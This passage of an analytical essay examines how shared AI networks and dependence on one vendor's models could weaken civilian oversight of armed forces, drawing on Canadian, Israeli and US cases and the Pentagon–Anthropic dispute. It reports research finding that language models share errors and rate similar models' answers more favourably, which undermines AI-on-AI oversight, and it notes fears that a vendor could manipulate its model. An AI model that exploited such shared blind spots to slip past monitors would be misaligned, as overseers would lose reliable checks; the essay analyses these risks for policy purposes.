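### Canada's single service

Paul Hellyer became Canada's defence minister in 1963 and concluded that his navy, army and air force were preparing for different wars. Keeping the services separate had not made them especially obedient. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the navy put ships to sea to support the Americans before the cabinet had made a decision. In 1964 Hellyer replaced the three service chiefs with a single chief of the defence staff. Rear Admiral William Landymore, who commanded the navy's Atlantic forces, openly opposed merging the services, and Hellyer removed him in 1966. In 1968 a new law merged them into one force with common ranks and, before long, a common green uniform.

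A test of what civilians could learn from the new force came almost at once, when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wanted to reconsider Canada's role in NATO. In early 1969 his defence and foreign affairs officials gave him papers that broadly supported the existing policy. Trudeau wanted a real alternative and got one from a small group under his adviser Ivan Head, which worked outside the departments. That April he announced a reduction of Canadian forces in Europe, and the government later halved them.

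Trudeau's lack of choice probably had more to do with very strong support for NATO in official Ottawa than with the merger. The single force was only a year old, and its officers had spent their careers in the old services. Canada's diplomats, who were not part of the merger, gave Trudeau much the same advice. A separate navy, with little to lose in Germany, might have argued for bringing the army and air force home, but there is no way to know.

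Later evidence is just as hard to interpret. In 1972 the government combined the military headquarters with the civilian defence department, so the officials who might have questioned the officers' advice were helping to write it. Any loss of independent advice after that could have come from either merger. Canada's forces are also small and expect to fight alongside much larger allies, which leaves fewer big choices to argue about.

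The merger also failed to make sailors, soldiers and pilots think alike. They still had largely separate careers, and they regained distinctive uniforms in the 1980s and the names Royal Canadian Navy, Canadian Army and Royal Canadian Air Force in 2011. Differences of outlook can survive in a single organisation, but civilians may not hear about them because disagreements reach the minister through one chief.

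### Israel's General Staff

The commanders of Israel's air force and navy answer to the chief of the General Staff, who also controls the ground forces. The General Staff includes the main strategic planners and Military Intelligence, which traditionally prepares the national intelligence estimate. In a 2007 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, the political scientist Kobi Michael called the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) an "epistemic authority", meaning that politicians treat the military's account of a situation as knowledge and so have little basis for questioning the advice that follows from it.

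The danger became clear in October 1973. Israeli Military Intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Early that month, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the command facing Egypt, wrote two papers arguing that a large Egyptian exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior did not forward them to headquarters. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

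The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended that the foreign ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, build up their own research so that the government would have more than one assessment. Sapolsky might have recommended the same. But the United States had several competing intelligence agencies in 1973, and they did not expect the war either, partly because they trusted Israel's judgment. More agencies would have helped only if some had been willing to reach their own conclusions.

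A more direct case came in July 2006, when Hezbollah, an armed group in Lebanon, captured two Israeli soldiers and the government went to war within hours. The Winograd Commission later found that the chief of the General Staff, Dan Halutz, had not told ministers about debates inside the IDF over whether the methods they had approved could achieve their aims. He also had not warned them how poorly prepared the army was for a large ground operation, though IDF assessments suggested that one would probably become necessary. Ministers needed to hear about the debates inside the IDF, but that information had to go through Halutz to reach them.

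Michael puts only part of the blame on the military's structure. He argues that politicians gave the IDF little direction and that the civilian bodies that might have developed their own strategic knowledge were weak, so officers filled the gap. The events of 2006 fit that explanation too. Neither Prime Minister Ehud Olmert nor his defence minister, Amir Peretz, had much military experience, and the commission faulted Olmert for deciding hastily, without asking for a detailed plan. Ministers with a strong staff of their own might have uncovered the IDF's internal disagreements even under a single General Staff.

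## What a shared AI command network would change

In 2006 Israeli ministers saw the IDF's assessments of its own ground forces only if the chief of the General Staff passed them on. A shared command network could have let ministers get them through any official with the right permissions. It could also have left ministers and officers dependent on whoever decided what the network recorded. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger in a real armed force, so any answer is an inference from the conditions that made rivalry useful in the past.

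### How far the United States has gone

The American military's biggest step towards such a network is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data into one picture for commanders. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, told the department to make Maven a programme of record, which has a settled place in the budget. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised people at every level (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System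 account access*).

Office work has moved onto common software too. GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, has largely displaced tools that the services built for themselves, such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. In one week in September, more than 2 million people used the portal, in a department of about three million (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The portal offers models from several companies, so the services share a platform but not a single model.

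Stanley's office, which runs Maven, used to be the Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the new name does not mark a technical advance.

The American military is still an AI-assisted force. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that its AI consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. The services also continue to plan separately. The Department of the Air Force announced its data and AI strategies in April (*DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*), and the Navy announced its own data strategy in July (*Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*, 2026). So the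 United States has part of a shared network, but its services still have separate budgets, careers and missions.

### One record in place of several reports

If the services had shared a network in 1960, Army analysts could have immediately opened the Air Force's closely held list of suspected Soviet launch sites, and would probably have found its weaknesses sooner.

With separate reporting chains, each service can apply its own definition of a suspected launch site, and civilians can see from a large difference between the counts that the definition matters. If a shared network sorts all the photographs by one definition, every service gets the same count. The interagency group that reviewed the Air Force's list threw out most of it because its members could sort the sites again for themselves. If software had labelled the sites by the Air Force's categories before anyone else saw the photographs,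 and the analysts had worked only from those labels, they would have had to use the same categories to check the Air Force's reasoning.

A shared record also contains only what somebody has chosen to collect. Steckler quotes a Navy technology officer who said the service captured "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce. Stanley said at a September conference that the Pentagon was good at using data for tactical purposes but not at connecting its logistics and supply chains. A civilian who consulted such a network about a long war might find excellent information on targets and very little on whether the ammunition would last. It would be easy to overlook that gap and assume there was no problem.

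Software can also remove information as it passes between users. In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations troops, told a congressional committee that they had used AI "bots" to turn top secret intelligence into a secret version within seconds. The AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that this made the intelligence easier to share with drone operators during the Iran war. This is a sensible use, and it could also help overseers, many of whom can't see what they need because of secrecy. But people with the lower clearance cannot tell what the software took out, and if every service used the same tool, they would all lose the same details.

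A calculation shows how much such a filter matters. In the earlier example, two rival services each had an independent 0.8 chance of finding and reporting a flaw, so the flaw stayed hidden 4 per cent of the time. Suppose a shared network gives them better evidence and raises each rival's chance to 0.9, but the network itself loses or mislabels the crucial record 10 per cent of the time. The flaw now stays hidden with probability

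0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.109

That is nearly three times as often as before, even though both rivals have become better critics. Adding more rivals cannot lower the figure below 10 per cent. A shared filter therefore has the same effect as a constant risk that the rivals will collude, but it requires no agreement between them.

On the same numbers, a shared network would leave civilians better off with two rivals if the filter hides the crucial record less than about 3 per cent of the time. With only one rival, the flaw stays hidden 20 per cent of the time without the network, and the filter can hide the record up to 11 per cent of the time before civilians are worse off. A shared network is therefore more useful on questions that few services are competent to judge, such as submarine warfare, than on questions that several already watch closely.

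### Who can look, and who keeps the record

Hegseth has already given civilians in the Pentagon a strong right to see the services' data. His January AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requires every service to keep catalogues of its data and deliver them to the central AI office (Department of War 2026). That office can direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. A service that refuses the office's request has seven days to justify itself to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can settle the matter or take it to the deputy secretary.

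Hegseth's rule reverses the usual burden of persuasion. In 1960 the chairman of the missile committee had to persuade the Air Force to show its list, but under the rule a service that wants to withhold information has to persuade a civilian to allow it. The catalogues matter as much as the deadline, because nobody can request a file without knowing it exists.

The rule is limited as a tool of oversight because Hegseth wrote it so that developers and operators could exploit the data, and it gives Congress no matching right. It also puts a great deal of power in one office. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found in November that the Super Intelligence Office's website named only its two most senior officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent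 that it matters who runs a program like Maven.

Kong was talking about accountability in general, but the point applies especially to civilian control. When each service kept its own records, a secretary who distrusted one set could ask for another. On a shared network, the people who decide how long to keep a log, or which alerts appear on a commander's screen, influence what every service and every overseer can find out. These people may be civilians, which would protect the secretary against the services but do little for a legislator who distrusts the secretary.

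Congress may also receive more of its information in reports written by AI. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes Pentagon officials encouraging the use of GenAI.mil for legally required reports to Congress. An AI-drafted report need not be worse than one written by a staff officer, and it might draw on more of the record. But it is less useful as a check if the AI relies on the same summaries as the officers whose work Congress is reviewing.

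### Could civilians do without rivals?

Defenders of shared networks can fairly reply that civilians wanted rival services mainly because they could not see inside any of them. If officials can read the test results, maintenance logs and war plans directly, they no longer need an admiral from a rival service to tell them that a bomber is vulnerable. They also avoid the leaks and exaggerations that made the 1949 hearings hard to use.

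Direct access to the services' records would help civilians most when the services collude, because civilians then learn nothing from their rivalry. In 1990 an official who could have opened the Air Force's planning files would have learned that it could accept much deeper cuts than the chiefs jointly backed, which no general wanted to volunteer. Adding more rival services does not help if they all join the deal, but a civilian who reads the records can get around it, unless the services have also agreed to keep the bad news out of them.

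Better records would also help honest rivals. A Navy officer with access to an Air Force test report could prove a weakness he could otherwise only allege, and the secretary could check his claim against the same report. Unsupported accusations should become less common because they would be easier to expose.

A network could also record what officers do after a decision. In the earlier example of Feaver's inequality, civilians who punished half of the shirking they discovered had to discover more than half of all shirking to make compliance worthwhile. If logs let them discover 80 per cent, they would need to punish only about a third of what they found. This would greatly help a politically weak president, like Clinton in Sulmasy and Yoo's account.

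Some of this gain would disappear as officers adjusted. They could settle a sensitive matter by telephone or learn which entries attract attention. Hegseth's strategy also ties future funding for AI projects mainly to measures of their use and effect on missions, which gives project managers a reason to produce impressive figures. Steckler recalls US Marines who fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. People who know what a system looks for can often evade it, and officers understand their own reporting systems better than most civilians do.

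The more serious difficulty is that access gives civilians information but not the motive to search it or the standing to use it. A neutral analyst with a bigger database still lacks the incentive that makes Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates search so hard. AI might compensate by making searches so easy that a small civilian office could examine every programme every week, but the office would still have to decide which of the thousands of anomalies to contest.

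It is harder for software to give civilians the professional authority to challenge the chiefs. Congress had good numbers on the Base Force, and McNamara had an Air Force study on missile defence, but neither had senior officers willing to oppose the chiefs. A defence secretary who had the network's data but no generals' support would be in much the same position.

The Pentagon also lacks people to examine the AI it has bought. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that a presidential memorandum in June made the reliability and control of military AI a priority without naming an office to be responsible for it. They also found that, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models, the department greatly increased the number of AI companies on its most secret networks without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate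 them. However, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a review of what the department had done about earlier advice. This kind of "police patrol" oversight doesn't depend on rivalry, but it usually comes well after the decision.

Direct access to the shared record therefore looks like a good substitute for a rival service's private information, but it probably wouldn't replace the rival's hostility. Civilians would gain most from having both direct access and rival services that are free to use the record against each other.

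### The value of testing twice

The services' habit of repeating one another's tests may be worth keeping for this reason. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) gives the example of the Navy wanting to adapt an Air Force system that predicts when aircraft engines will need repair. The Navy's testers would start over. They would have no duty to accept the Air Force's evidence, or even to read it, because each service decides how large a sample to demand and which attacks a system must survive.

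Courtney, a naval engineering officer, sees this mainly as waste, and he has a point, because repeating a sound test on a harmless maintenance tool protects nobody. All three services he studied routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of public release.

When a second service tests a system, civilians get an assessment from people who did not choose it and may be glad to find faults in it. Common formats for describing data and models would let Navy testers understand the Air Force's results and challenge them. Requiring every service to accept another's approval automatically would save more time, but it would remove the second test. The department could reasonably accept other services' approvals for routine tools and keep separate tests for systems that choose targets or advise on war plans.

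### Missions, money and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In March 1948 James Forrestal, the first US secretary of defence, met the Joint Chiefs at Key West, Florida, to divide up the services' work. According to a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, he asked them, "Who will do what with what?" Drones and other autonomous weapons have reopened that question, and a shared network would not settle it. The Army and the Navy can look at the same map and still disagree about whether to hold a strait with shore-based missiles or unmanned boats. As long as each has its own budget, the service that wins the argument gets more money, which gives the other a reason to look for a better idea.

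A shared network could even make the contest between the services fairer. For example, shared test data would have made it harder for the Navy and the Air Force to leave civilians with the wrong idea of Polaris's accuracy.

Reorganisation is the greater threat to competition. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wanted to combine buying drones with using them in operations, so that troops and engineers could improve them quickly. In a memo of 30 November, the officials in charge of the project aimed for the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) adds that they plan to consult Congress about "service-like authorities" for it. If Congress does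 not pass a law, they wrote, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

Hegseth has practical reasons for doing this. The services have mostly bought drones separately, and some of the duplication resembles Thor and Jupiter more than Polaris. The heads of two services had already asked for more unity. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said that the Navy and the Marine Corps should not build "two versions of the same autonomous future," according to DefenseScoop's *Military leaders want a more integrated, joint approach to drone dominance*. General Eric Smith, the head of the Marine Corps, agreed and said the budget would not support two versions. He wanted a single set of standards that many companies could meet. That would preserve competition among manufacturers, which helps with price and quality, but manufacturers seldom tell a defence secretary that a whole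 class of warship is unnecessary, as a rival service might.

The command's effect on rivalry will depend on its powers. If it decides which drones all the services buy and how they use them, civilians will get one theory of autonomous warfare, and the services will have little reason to develop another. If it has its own money and the services keep their own programmes, it could become a new competitor. A commander promoting cheap unmanned boats might give Congress criticisms of aircraft carriers that no admiral would. The administration's 2027 budget request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon team that buys drones. A command with a budget that large could threaten established programmes, much as the Navy's missile submarines once threatened the Air Force's bombers.

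Career incentives, however, may discourage officers from challenging their own services. Hegseth is creating new specialities in autonomy within each service, and the November memo set a deadline for directing the services on career fields in robotics. The officers who join them will presumably still depend on their own services for promotion. If Rosen is right about promotions, a naval drone specialist who hopes to become an admiral will hesitate to argue that drones can replace the ships other admirals command. Special Operations Command already works in roughly this way. It has its own buying powers, but its people depend on the services for their careers. It has become very good at its own missions and has not regularly argued against the big services' main programmes.

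The services have moved quickly to secure a place in the new arrangement. The day after Hegseth's speech, the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to set up its own command for autonomous systems and put one office in charge of buying the most important ones. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, notes that Telle cited Hegseth's guidance, so the Army may simply have been quick to obey. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that every service will have its own component under the new command.

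Those components could keep rival ideas alive inside the command. The services could also use the command to divide money among themselves, as Weiner argues they did under strong chairmen. Civilians will be able to tell which is happening fairly soon. If the command's early budgets give each service a steady share, the components have probably struck a bargain. If one service loses a programme to another and complains to Congress, the services are still competing.

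### Mavericks with an AI staff

A shared network could greatly help officers who disagree with their superiors. In October 1973, Lieutenant Siman-Tov's superior could not have blocked his warnings so easily if Israeli analysts elsewhere had been able to find them on a network. The Marine Corps's new accounts could likewise let a captain examine some of the same data as headquarters, on networks the captain is allowed to use.

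AI could also give a dissenter the equivalent of a staff, which only institutions used to have. The Howze Board needed nearly 300 people to turn the Army aviators' ideas about helicopters into a plan. An officer with a good planning tool might now estimate the cost of several versions of a new division in a week. Civilians would then receive more well-developed alternatives, but also more polished bad ones, and would still have to tell the good from the bad.

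The main obstacle is evidence, because an AI system that works from existing records will have the most information on what the service already considers important. In 1961 the Army had files on trucks and very little on how an infantry company fights when it arrives by helicopter. Colonel Vanderpool's team learned about armed helicopters by bolting weapons onto them, which taught them more than any study of the Army's files could have.

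Hegseth's strategy could make it harder for an officer to run such trials today, for example to test how well a brigade fights after losing its network. The strategy directs the Pentagon's programme evaluation office to review exercises and experiments that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems, with a view to adjusting their resources. The rule is meant to stop units from ignoring new technology, but it may also discourage the trials most likely to show where the technology fails, unless the reviewers make exceptions.

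Scale makes independent checking harder still. Steckler cites an official who said that the military could once process fewer than 100 targets a day, that image-recognition software raised this to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. If checking a target against other evidence took an officer ten minutes, two officers working eight-hour shifts could check about 100 targets a day, but 5,000 would require about 104 officers. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this worry at a September hearing in Washington.

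A determined officer could check a random sample of targets instead of all of them. If 5 per cent of the targets are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain at least one error more than 99 times in 100, and about five on average. That would be enough to start an argument. But the officer would need permission to draw the sample, and evidence from outside the system, such as raw video or a report from the ground. If the officer has only the network's own summary to check against, the errors may look correct. The network could also log the officer's searches, so a hostile superior might learn about the investigation before any civilian did.

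Some senior officers have publicly expressed doubts about battlefield AI. At a special forces conference in Florida in May 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said troops had to be "very careful" about using AI in attacks. He could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but said people first had to be confident that it would strike only what they intended. The command's top acquisition official, Melissa Johnson, said AI should enhance operators' judgment, not replace it. AP contrasts their remarks with Hegseth's push for speed. His January strategy said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

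Bradley didn't reject his service's doctrine, and Helen Toner, who leads CSET, told AP that the public often underestimates how cautiously the American military approaches new technology. His position was unusual because it reversed the pattern in Posen's theory, in which civilians look for dissenting officers to help them speed up a reluctant service. Here the civilian secretary wanted to go faster and experienced officers were urging care. The civilians with the most use for such officers are therefore members of Congress, who can ask them to testify.

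General warnings are of limited use to legislators. Bradley cited no failed test or mistaken strike in the remarks AP reported, so a member of Congress could not have used those remarks to challenge a particular system. Officers would need evaluation results to give more specific warnings, and the department has been slow to make any public. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects and made no statement about their status.

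Steckler wants the Pentagon to reward candid feedback from the people who use these systems. This would help today, while officers can still compare the software's advice with what they learned before they had it. Kane and Chaudhry already worry that operators will defer too readily to recommendations written in fluent prose with precise coordinates. Bradley could draw on a military career that began long before Maven. In an AI-run force, officers who reached his rank might have spent most of their careers approving AI-drafted plans, and they would have much less independent experience to help them challenge one.

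## What dependence on one vendor's models would change

Officers who have rarely planned without AI will depend heavily on the model that drafts their plans. If the Army and the Navy use the same model, their reports to a defence secretary may rest on the same judgment even if the two services are hostile to each other.

Two services that use the same vendor's model could overlook the same flaw in a weapon without colluding. Suppose the Air Force wants a new bomber and the Navy tells its analysts to find out what is wrong with it. They have a model summarise the test data, list the ways the bomber could fail and estimate how likely each one is. The Air Force's staff used the same model in much the same way to write the proposal. If the model handles some new kind of air defence badly, that danger will be missing from both services' analyses. The Navy will still criticise the bomber as fiercely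 as ever, but for its price or range.

In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an American official who already refuses to look at staff work unless it has been run through AI at least once. Another official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems, where users could not yet build AI agents. Staff can therefore still work without these tools if they have to, which would not be true in an AI-run force.

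### What a shared blind spot costs

In the earlier example, each of two rival services missed a flaw with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Call that probability q. If the misses instead have correlation r, the chance that both services miss the flaw is

q² + rq(1 − q)

This follows from the definition of correlation, which here is the covariance of the two misses divided by the variance of either one. The covariance is the chance that both misses happen minus q², and the variance is q(1 − q). Substituting these and rearranging gives the formula.

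The last column of the table gives the chance that a weapons programme has a serious flaw when neither service has reported one, assuming that one programme in four has such a flaw and that the services raise no false alarms.

| Correlation r | Both services miss a flaw | Second misses it if the first has | Programme is flawed though neither objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 3.8% |
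| 1 | 20% | 100% | 6.3% |

At r = 1 the second service adds nothing, because the secretary would have learned as much from one.

The formula assumes that both services miss flaws equally often, that each reports whatever it finds, and that one value of r fits every kind of flaw. The last assumption is the least realistic, because two services using one model might disagree about the cost of a ship but make the same mistakes about a new Chinese missile.

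The same result follows if the services share a single judgment a fraction r of the time and judge independently otherwise. Adding services then cannot reduce the chance of a miss below r × q, where q is the chance that a single service misses. With r = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the floor is 10 per cent.

A common model could still leave civilians better off if it were good enough. Two independent rivals that each miss 20 per cent of flaws jointly miss 4 per cent. To match that, services whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 would each have to miss no more than about 7.4 per cent, and services with a correlation of 1 no more than 4 per cent. Human services' misses are also correlated, as their shared ignorance about Soviet missiles showed. If that correlation was 0.2, two services that each missed 20 per cent of flaws jointly missed 7.2 per cent, and a single model that missed 7 per cent would do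 slightly better. Models are improving fast enough to make this plausible for familiar problems. It is less plausible for new weapons and new enemies, because there is the least training data on them, and civilians most need a second opinion in those cases.

### What tests of language models have found

A secretary might try to avoid the problem by giving each service a different company's model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different the models are. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

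Results from Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

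Changing supplier reduced shared errors only a little. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies, by about two percentage points on Helm and about seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A department that bought one for its army and the other for its navy would have received nearly the same advice from both.

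Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used language models to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. If 20 employers had each picked a quarter at random, fewer than one applicant in 300 would have been rejected by all of them. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about one in five got no interview anywhere. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every rejection was an error. Still, the result shows that extra reviewers can add little when they judge alike.

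Goel, Strüber and colleagues asked whether one model can check another in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Accurate models often agree because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each 90 per cent accurate will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured similarity after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Across 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even though they compared only models from different developers.

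Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the marked models. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model made by Meta, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41. A secretary's office that used AI to mark the services' reports could likewise approve a report because its errors matched those of the office's own model.

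Forecasting is closer to military advice, because forecasters and military advisers both give opinions before anyone knows the answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work that Spiro cites. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were.

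The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models had in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so two forecasters who said 50 per cent every time would have perfectly correlated errors even if all they shared was a lack of knowledge. The models were also fairly old, and much less accurate than the site's human forecasters. Spiro found no sign that those forecasters had picked up the models' biases, but the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

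More recent work suggests it may be possible to find models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers with many patterns in common compress well. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The pairs least alike by this measure had about half as much shared failure, beyond chance, as the pairs most alike. Sorting the pairs by how much their answers differed in meaning instead showed almost no difference in shared failure. A buyer therefore cannot assume that two models will fail on different problems just because their answers disagree.

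### From test questions to military advice

None of these studies tested models on whether a bomber could survive or an invasion plan would work, and none supplies a value of r for the formula. The 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues report is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas r depends on how often both are wrong. Two models could rarely be wrong on the same question and still give the same answer whenever they were.

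Several features of staff work should make the services' errors less alike than the models' errors on tests. The Navy and the Air Force would give their models different documents and instructions. A model told to find every fault in a bomber will probably write a more critical report than one asked for a summary. Officers would then edit the drafts, and some of them know things that aren't in any document. Some of the agreement in the tests may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

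On the other hand, most of the research compares different models, while services that depended on one vendor might well use the same one. Shared mistakes are also harder to discover in military questions than on a test with an answer key, because a war plan may sit unused for twenty years. Different instructions help only with dangers that the model can recognise. A model told to criticise the bomber harshly will not bring up an air defence system that it does not understand.

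The evidence therefore gives good reason to expect that the services' errors would become more alike if one model drafted their analyses, and that changing vendors would undo only part of this. The evidence on how much more alike they would become is poor. That depends on how much officers change the drafts, which nobody has measured in a military staff.

### The vendor as another agent

When the services use a company's model for drafting, the secretary has to worry about the company as well as the officers. The vendor has hidden information because it knows more than its customer about how it trained the model and where the model fails. It can also take hidden action by changing the model's behaviour in the next version in ways the customer may not notice. Its interests include revenue, its reputation with other customers and staff, and sometimes principles about how people should use its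 product.

Rival services have less reason to expose flaws in a vendor's model when they all use it. The Navy gains much less from revealing a flaw in a model its own staff use every day than from revealing one in an Air Force bomber, because revealing the model's flaw would also discredit the Navy's work. Rival vendors have a stronger motive because they want the contract. They also understand the technology, but they may not have access to the classified systems where the model runs.

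Feaver's inequality applies to vendors too, but a department that depends on a single supplier also hurts itself when it punishes that supplier, as the Pentagon discovered in 2026.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a dispute that arose between them that autumn, during talks about using Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

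Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department made military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The department argued that a private company should not limit lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. The company called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to that use.

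On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He said that if it refused, he might declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

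Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which have so far reached opposite results:

- **San Francisco.** Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation on 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) recorded in its brief for the other case. On 27 August she ruled that it was unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no real basis for expecting sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.
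- **Washington.** The federal appeals court there refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work.

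The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different statutes. The one Lin applied concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the Washington majority read its statute more broadly, so a company's good intentions did not matter. The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. It also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had not meant the law the majority applied to cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

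Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the case. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company puts its lost business in the billions of dollars.

Both sides have a serious point about civilian control. If a vendor can decide which lawful operations its software will support, elected leaders have lost some of their authority to a company. But Anthropic was also telling its customer that its own product was not good enough for a particular job. Suppliers seldom admit this, and civilian leaders need to hear it. According to Lin's account of the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.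 Those vendors may have had models better suited to the work, or they may have been keener to get the contract.

Penalizing one vendor for bringing up limits could make others less forthcoming, much as the threat of retaliation can silence a service. Henderson thought that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The department can reply that vendors are free to describe a weakness as long as they don't insist on a veto. If vendors believed this, they could still speak candidly, but the two courts' disagreement about why Hegseth acted gives them some reason to doubt it.

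Congress learned little from the department about the decision. The law at issue in Lin's case required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate. Lin found that he sent six identical letters that included neither.

### Why Michael wanted more than one model

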